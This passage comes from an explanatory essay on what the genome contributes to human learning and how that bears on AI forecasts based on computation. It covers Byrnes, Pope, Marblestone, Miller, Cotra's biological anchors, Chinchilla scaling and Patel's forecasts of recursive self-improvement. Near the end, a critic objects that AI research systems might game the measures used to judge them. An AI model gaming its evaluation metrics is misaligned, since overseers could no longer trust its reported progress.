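Byrnes had already argued for the source-code version of the analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), using the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. In this example, evolution corresponds to the engineers who wrote the code, not to any part of the program's training run.

Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves because automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to design by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, he argues, take a lot of compute, sometimes running for weeks, and depend on fairly simple principles, such as "things are often composed of other things". In-context learning is an awkward case for this argument because it came out of training without anyone designing it. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3,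 OpenAI's 2020 language model, was an example, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for human-level AI.

If Byrnes is right, the data gap must come from the learning algorithm, the wiring, the training signals, or the data itself.

Quintin Pope points out another difference between evolution and pretraining in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which argues against using human history to predict a sudden jump in AI abilities. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, all of which are lost at death. Evolution then makes one small change to the population's genes. In pretraining, each step starts with the weights from the previous step, so learning accumulates directly.

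Children don't inherit what their ancestors learned, so the millions of dogs those ancestors saw are a poor measure of what a child inherits. Evolution may still have shaped the brain's starting weights. Midler and Pan Vazquez's networks also lost everything they learned in each generation, and selection still improved their starting weights.

Human culture keeps some of what each generation learns from being lost. Pope estimates that if one part in 10,000 of it survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Children benefit from lessons that earlier generations have selected and improved. But language models train on much of the same material, so culture alone does not explain why they need more of it than children do.

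### Inherited rewards

Adam Marblestone, the chief executive of Convergent Research, thinks evolution's most important contribution may be the brain's training signals. Developers usually train a neural network with a simple loss function, a measure of error such as how badly it predicted the next word. In Patel's December 2025 interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone suggested that the brain has many specific loss and reward functions for different areas and stages of development. He compared them to "a lot of Python code" that sets a curriculum for each part of the brain.

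His essay in the magazine Asterisk gives an example of how such a curriculum could save data. In a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, an infant starts with a simple detector for one thing making another move. The thing causing the movement is usually a hand, so the detector gives the infant examples for learning to recognise hands. People tend to look at hands, which helps the infant learn to follow gaze. A few innate cues can therefore supply labels that a developer would otherwise have to pay for.

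The same principle could attach instincts to ideas that didn't exist when those instincts evolved. Marblestone illustrates Byrnes's proposal with a fear of spiders. The brainstem makes a person flinch at something small, dark and fast. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from activity across the cortex, and soon the word "spider" is enough to cause alarm. The genome doesn't need to specify which neurons will represent the word.

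Marblestone's evidence includes a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's theory would put most of the innate detail. But the variety of cell types doesn't show what the cells compute, and Marblestone calls his emphasis on loss functions a hunch. The idea also explains social learning more easily than mathematics, for which nobody has identified comparable innate signals.

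### The objection from heritable values

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a different objection in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He criticised shard theory, Pope and Alex Turner's account of human values, which assumes that most brain circuits learn from scratch. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences. Twin studies find that many political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable. The heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age, but Miller argued that it should fall if experience filled in an initially random cortex. He also cited evidence that genes influence the structure of the cortex.

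Byrnes replied that people inherit different reward functions, whose effects take time to appear. A sheltered child disposed towards authoritarian ideas may never hear any. As an adult, she meets more people and arguments, and settles on the views she finds most rewarding. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes adds that parents have much less control over this process than they might think. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might get that inner reward 3,000 times a day, whereas a parent might offer praise a few times, often for the wrong thing.

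Genes could also affect values by changing the settings of the learning algorithm. One commenter on Miller's post suggested that people inherit different levels of curiosity and different schedules for how fast parts of the brain learn, and that small differences could have large effects by adulthood. Byrnes says the cortex's connections are random only at a small scale. Its large-scale wiring is innate, so he expects genes to influence its structure.

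Pope was surprised that Miller had read shard theory as a blank-slate theory, and guessed that genes account for about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Miller answered that the theory still neglects what behaviour evolved to do. He also pointed out that genes can rely on regular features of the world, such as gravity, to help build a brain, just as lungs need air to develop properly but don't learn their structure from it.

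Heritability can't settle the dispute, because it measures how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences, not how genes produce that variation. Inherited weights, rewards or learning settings could all make identical twins more alike than other siblings. Byrnes's reply shows that heritable values are compatible with learning from scratch, but it is incomplete for abstract values. He says he doesn't yet know what sort of reward function would make someone sympathetic to authoritarianism.

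## What each view implies for forecasts based on computation

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to predict the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She first estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods. Then she projected when someone could afford to train it, as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and better algorithms reduced the FLOP needed.

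The first number was the hard one to estimate. Cotra made six guesses based on biology, and three of them correspond closely to views of what the genome contributes.

### Three anchors

The lifetime anchor counts only the computation in one person's brain. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and allowed a billion seconds (about 32 years) for a person to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

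She then multiplied this by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because GPT-3 had already trained on about a hundred lifetimes of reading. Babies may also inherit "baked-in priors" about faces, language and physics, which a model might need extra computation to acquire. Her lifetime estimate therefore already includes a small allowance for evolution. Companies could already afford the lowest amounts of computation in the range and had not produced transformative AI, so she gave those amounts less probability, which raised the median to 10²⁸.

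The evolution anchor counts the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons, over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons perform about 10,000 FLOP a second, and assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time:

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The blogger Scott Alexander mistakenly gives this anchor as 10⁴⁵ in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's factors multiply to 10⁴¹, which is also her median.

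For the genome anchor, Cotra imagined developers searching for something as compact as a genome. The model has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, ten times her figure for the brain. The search is for an ability such as fast learning, which pays off only over a long stretch of life, so each test lasts about five years of the model's experience, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds. One test per adjustable number gives:

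7.5 × 10⁸ tests × 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second = 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP

Cotra estimated the number of tests from data on existing networks instead, and her median came to 3 × 10³³.

| View of the genome | What training has to reproduce | Anchor | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights that took all of natural selection to find | Evolution's whole search | Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
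| A compact recipe for a good learner, which a better search could find | A search over recipes, with years of life as each test | Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |
| Source code that people can write themselves | One lifetime of learning | Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP |

The trained-weights version of the analogy supports the evolution anchor, because developers who start from random weights have to make up for everything that selection built into the brain's starting weights. They may be able to do this with less computation than evolution used. If Karpathy is right that internet text can stand in for evolution, developers can copy evolution's results without rerunning it, and the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP is only an upper limit. The in-context version fits the genome anchor better, since its outer loop produces a learner and each life tests that learner once. The source-code version supports the lifetime anchor,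 but that figure leaves out the computation used in failed experiments before developers find the right code.

Cotra doubted all three. She calculated that if the genome anchor were right, training a network the size of a mouse's brain that could pick up new video games would have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020, and nobody had managed it. According to the research group Epoch AI, she gave the evolution and genome anchors 10% of the weight each and the lifetime anchor 5%. She gave another 65% to three anchors that assume an ordinary neural network running at about the speed of a brain, with medians from 10³¹ to 10³⁸. The last 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low.

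Training runs passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP some time ago. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by one estimate. For 2026, *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion weights. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, so 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP if every weight processes every token, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ if only a tenth of them do, which is a common design. The largest runs of 2026 therefore probably used between a hundred and a thousand times the computation of Cotra's 32-year-old brain, but they didn't produce a model that learns from as little data as a person. The lifetime figure can't be right for today's training methods, though it could be right for a better algorithm nobody has found yet.

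### Worms, soil and aeroplanes

Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP covers the computation done by brains during evolution but leaves out the environment they evolved in. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, credit this objection to Nuño Sempere. Cotra expected environments to take much less computation than the models acting in them. That is reasonable for a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP a second to play a video game, but not for a nematode. Almost any simulation of the soil and bacteria around the worm would take more computation than the worm itself, which uses only 10,000 FLOP a second.

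Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment but made little progress, so they looked for an upper limit instead. They converted the total energy that Earth has received from the Sun into FLOP at the rate a human body achieves, which gave at most 2 × 10⁴⁰. Using the brain's rate gave 6 × 10⁴⁰. Both are a little below Cotra's figure. But this limit covers only what living things could have computed, and a computer would also have to simulate nonliving parts of the environment, such as soil.

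Other corrections would lower the anchor. Cotra points out that developers could use smaller populations than nature did and measure success with less noise. She left these reductions out, partly to offset computation she might have failed to count. Nobody knows whether they outweigh the computation needed to simulate a world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method because engineers don't have to take biology's route. By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, just as people who couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 could build one by 1920. When pressed for an anchor, he placed it somewhere between a human childhood and evolution, which eventually finds good designs by blind chance. That is a range of 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra's defenders can accept most of this. Epoch AI describes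 training one giant model as an unusually brute-force path. The date forecast for that path can therefore serve as a soft upper bound, since a cleverer path would only bring the date forward.

### Why the forecast came out late

Cotra's model gave 2052 as the median year, which Alexander says no longer looks plausible. He blames one input, algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the observed rate was about 200%, so efficiency roughly tripled each year. With spending and cheaper chips included, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the observed rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the forecast moved to 2030.

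Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a broad task to lag behind progress on a narrow benchmark.

"Algorithmic progress" here includes better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Jerry Han combined model designs and public text collections from different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times more efficient. Their training runs were tiny, at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the same split holds at the frontier, much of the speed-up that Cotra missed came from choosing better text, and learning algorithms improved much more slowly.

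Alexander also finds that the choice of anchor mattered little. Keeping only the anchor he thinks most plausible, a brain-sized network whose tests last hours to days, barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out. They cancel only in an average, so the choice still matters to someone who is sure of one view of the genome. The medians for the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. Closing that gap would take 23 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 13 years at 10.7-fold. Faster growth has made the dispute about the genome less important to the date, but 13 years is still a large difference.

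A LessWrong user who replied to Alexander was more critical, comparing the method to an economist who gives some weight to the Second Coming and some to aliens sharing their technology, then defends the forecast because the two cancel out. A sensible middle estimate doesn't make the method trustworthy. The analogy is harsh but fair about the worms, whose 10⁴¹ FLOP has no obvious connection to what an engineer would need.

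The reply also disputes Alexander's claim that no new paradigm had arrived. Models now do much more computation while answering a question. This let GPT-5 improve on GPT-4 with less than about ten times the training computation, whereas earlier generations had needed a hundred times. One commenter objected that this extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it changes the long-run trend very little. Newer evidence does count against smooth progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The models' loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

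### Training on a gaming GPU

Byrnes's own estimate is lower than the unadjusted lifetime anchor. In 2025 he guessed that AI as capable and as fast as a person would need about one consumer gaming GPU, even to train from scratch. Such a chip performs very roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Over Cotra's billion seconds, it would perform about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of her figure for a human lifetime.

The LessWrong post that counted a child's visual data in bits argues that this figure is too low by a factor of at least 1,000, mainly because most known ways of learning from less data use more computation on each piece of it. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 game-playing program, learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games, though it did very badly on some that need long exploration. Yang and colleagues (2025) made a similar trade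 when text was scarce. They trained a model to write new documents related to ones in its corpus, then added these to the training data. This achieved up to 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have brought, but generating the documents took extra computation.

Not every result fits this pattern. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of abstract patterns, each generated by a random rule that the model had to infer. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than it would have without this training. That saved both data and computation, but by a very small factor compared with the human lead.

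Byrnes replied in the comments that he expects low requirements mainly because of a guess about how much computation the brain does, not because of sample efficiency. He also doubts that people multiply their experience by imagining more of it, because somebody playing chess in their head has mostly stopped attending to the outside world, so the imagined practice replaces real experience instead of adding to it. A commenter asked whether the practice could be unconscious and much faster than real time, and Byrnes found that implausible.

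Byrnes also set a test that no known algorithm can pass, which is to spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive a car in 30 hours. The post's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. That is far more than 30 hours, so the author in effect concedes a good part of Byrnes's point.

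The post is persuasive about known methods, but the compute they need is weak evidence of how much an undiscovered algorithm would need. Byrnes's figure is also hard to check, since he says it rests "largely on lots of opinions" about what the brain computes.

### Does brain size explain the gap?

The brain has perhaps 20 times as many synapses as a frontier model has weights, and larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula to this relationship, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after one of their models:

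*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can remove, and *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are fitted constants. The second term is the penalty for having too few weights, and the third for having too little data.

Suppose developers have a fixed amount of computation, which is proportional to *N* × *D*, and divide it between weights and data so as to minimise the loss. At the best division, a 1% increase in *N* must reduce the loss exactly as much as a 1% increase in *D*:

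*a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ

The size penalty is therefore *b*/*a* times the data penalty, and the two together equal (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ. With unlimited weights the size penalty disappears, and the data penalty alone can rise to that total without making the model worse. If *D*′ is the smaller amount of data that is now enough:

*B*/*D*′ᵇ = (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*)

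Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.28, so unlimited weights would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula and got 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers that factor to about 7. With the 2022 estimates, using 20 times as many weights, roughly the size of a brain, would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 4.5. Patel, who rounds the limit to 10, concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether", because the gap in language data is at least 80,000-fold.

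The limit applies only to models that start with the best division of computation between size and data. Developers often train smaller models on extra data to make them cheaper to run, and these models would gain more from added size. Llama 3's 70-billion-weight model was trained on over 200 tokens per weight, yet its factor under the 2022 formula is still only about 12. For size alone to explain a 200,000-fold gap, the size penalty would have to start about 30 times as large as the data penalty, but for Llama 3 the two are almost equal.

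The formula also assumes that one synapse is equivalent to one weight, that networks far larger than any in the original experiments follow the same curve, and that developers keep training in the usual way. The writer Gwern challenges the last assumption in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He proposes training enormous networks for relatively few steps on a small, varied and heavily filtered dataset, with very large changes to the weights at each step. He expects such a network to perform poorly for most of its training and retain few details, then suddenly reach a solution that generalises as people do. He thinks this could also explain why people forget so much of what they read and nearly all of their early childhood.

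If Gwern's proposal worked, it would need relatively little compute and no new brain-like algorithm. Training a network with 100 trillion weights for one pass over 200 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the figure for Byrnes's gaming GPU. But Gwern calls the proposal speculative and suggests testing it on arithmetic and small images with networks of several trillion weights. Until somebody does, the evidence favours Patel's conclusion that making today's models bigger can close only a small part of the gap.

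### Patel's shorter forecast

Patel made that argument in June 2026, but by November he had shortened his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind, although he still did not think that models learn efficiently. AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel thinks AI research suits models even better than mathematics does, because so much of it consists of trying ideas and checking whether a number improves. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still describes models as worse than people at almost everything, but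 he expects them to become very good at AI research first and then to find the learning methods they lack. He suggests that one measure they could work to improve is how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, which is a measure of sample efficiency.

On this plan, AI systems that do research take over the outer loop. They can search for an algorithm that learns from as little data as a child does, even if they need far more data themselves. A forecast can therefore be short despite a large data gap, as long as extensive trial and error can find the missing algorithm. Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, objected that somebody must first define measures that models can't game. Patel answers that a real improvement in learning should show up on many measures at once, just as the transformer, designed for translation, also turned out to work for images.

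Others who expect AI to automate most work disagree by a decade or more about when it will happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.
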